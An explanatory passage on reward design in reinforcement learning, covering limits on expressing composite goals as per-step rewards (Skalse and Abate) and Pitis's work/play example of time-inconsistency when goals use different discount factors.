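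They also ask whether one per-step reward's return can be a transformed version of another's. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every conceivable trajectory is considered, the only possible order-preserving transformations are rescaling and shifting, which rules out exponentials. A trajectory's optimality likelihood p is the exponential of its return, so a per-step reward can express log p but not p.

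A reward that depends only on the current state and action can still represent multiplying likelihoods, which only adds the rewards, but it can't represent mixing whole trajectories. With mixing, the best choice depends on what the robot has already done, as we saw when it chose A or B twice.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for environments where each state can be reached in only one way. There, the designer can give all the reward at the end and transform it freely. They consider this minor because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another environment.

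This is important for language models because their state records everything the model has written, so developers can reward a complete response with a product, a minimum or a gate. Goals that differ only in their final rewards, as in exact mixing and the Boolean task algebra, avoid the restriction in a similar way, because we combine the rewards only once, when the task ends.

Other agents need to keep running totals of their rewards, as before, or use a different learning method. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the composite goal is a smooth function of the expected returns, as Nash's product is, an agent could adjust its policy directly to increase that function.

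Even a weighted sum can be impossible to express if the goals discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
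| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan is to play for one more day, so the person keeps playing and ends up following the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that no per-step reward avoids this in general. Suppose the component and composite preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and don't change just because time passes, and the composite is indifferent whenever all the components are. If the composite must also be defined for any combination of component goals and depend on each of them, the goals must all share one discount factor.

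Pitis's solution adds one number per goal to the agent's state, to track how far that goal's weight has shrunk. Judged on the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the person still uses those weights on the second day, they go to work.
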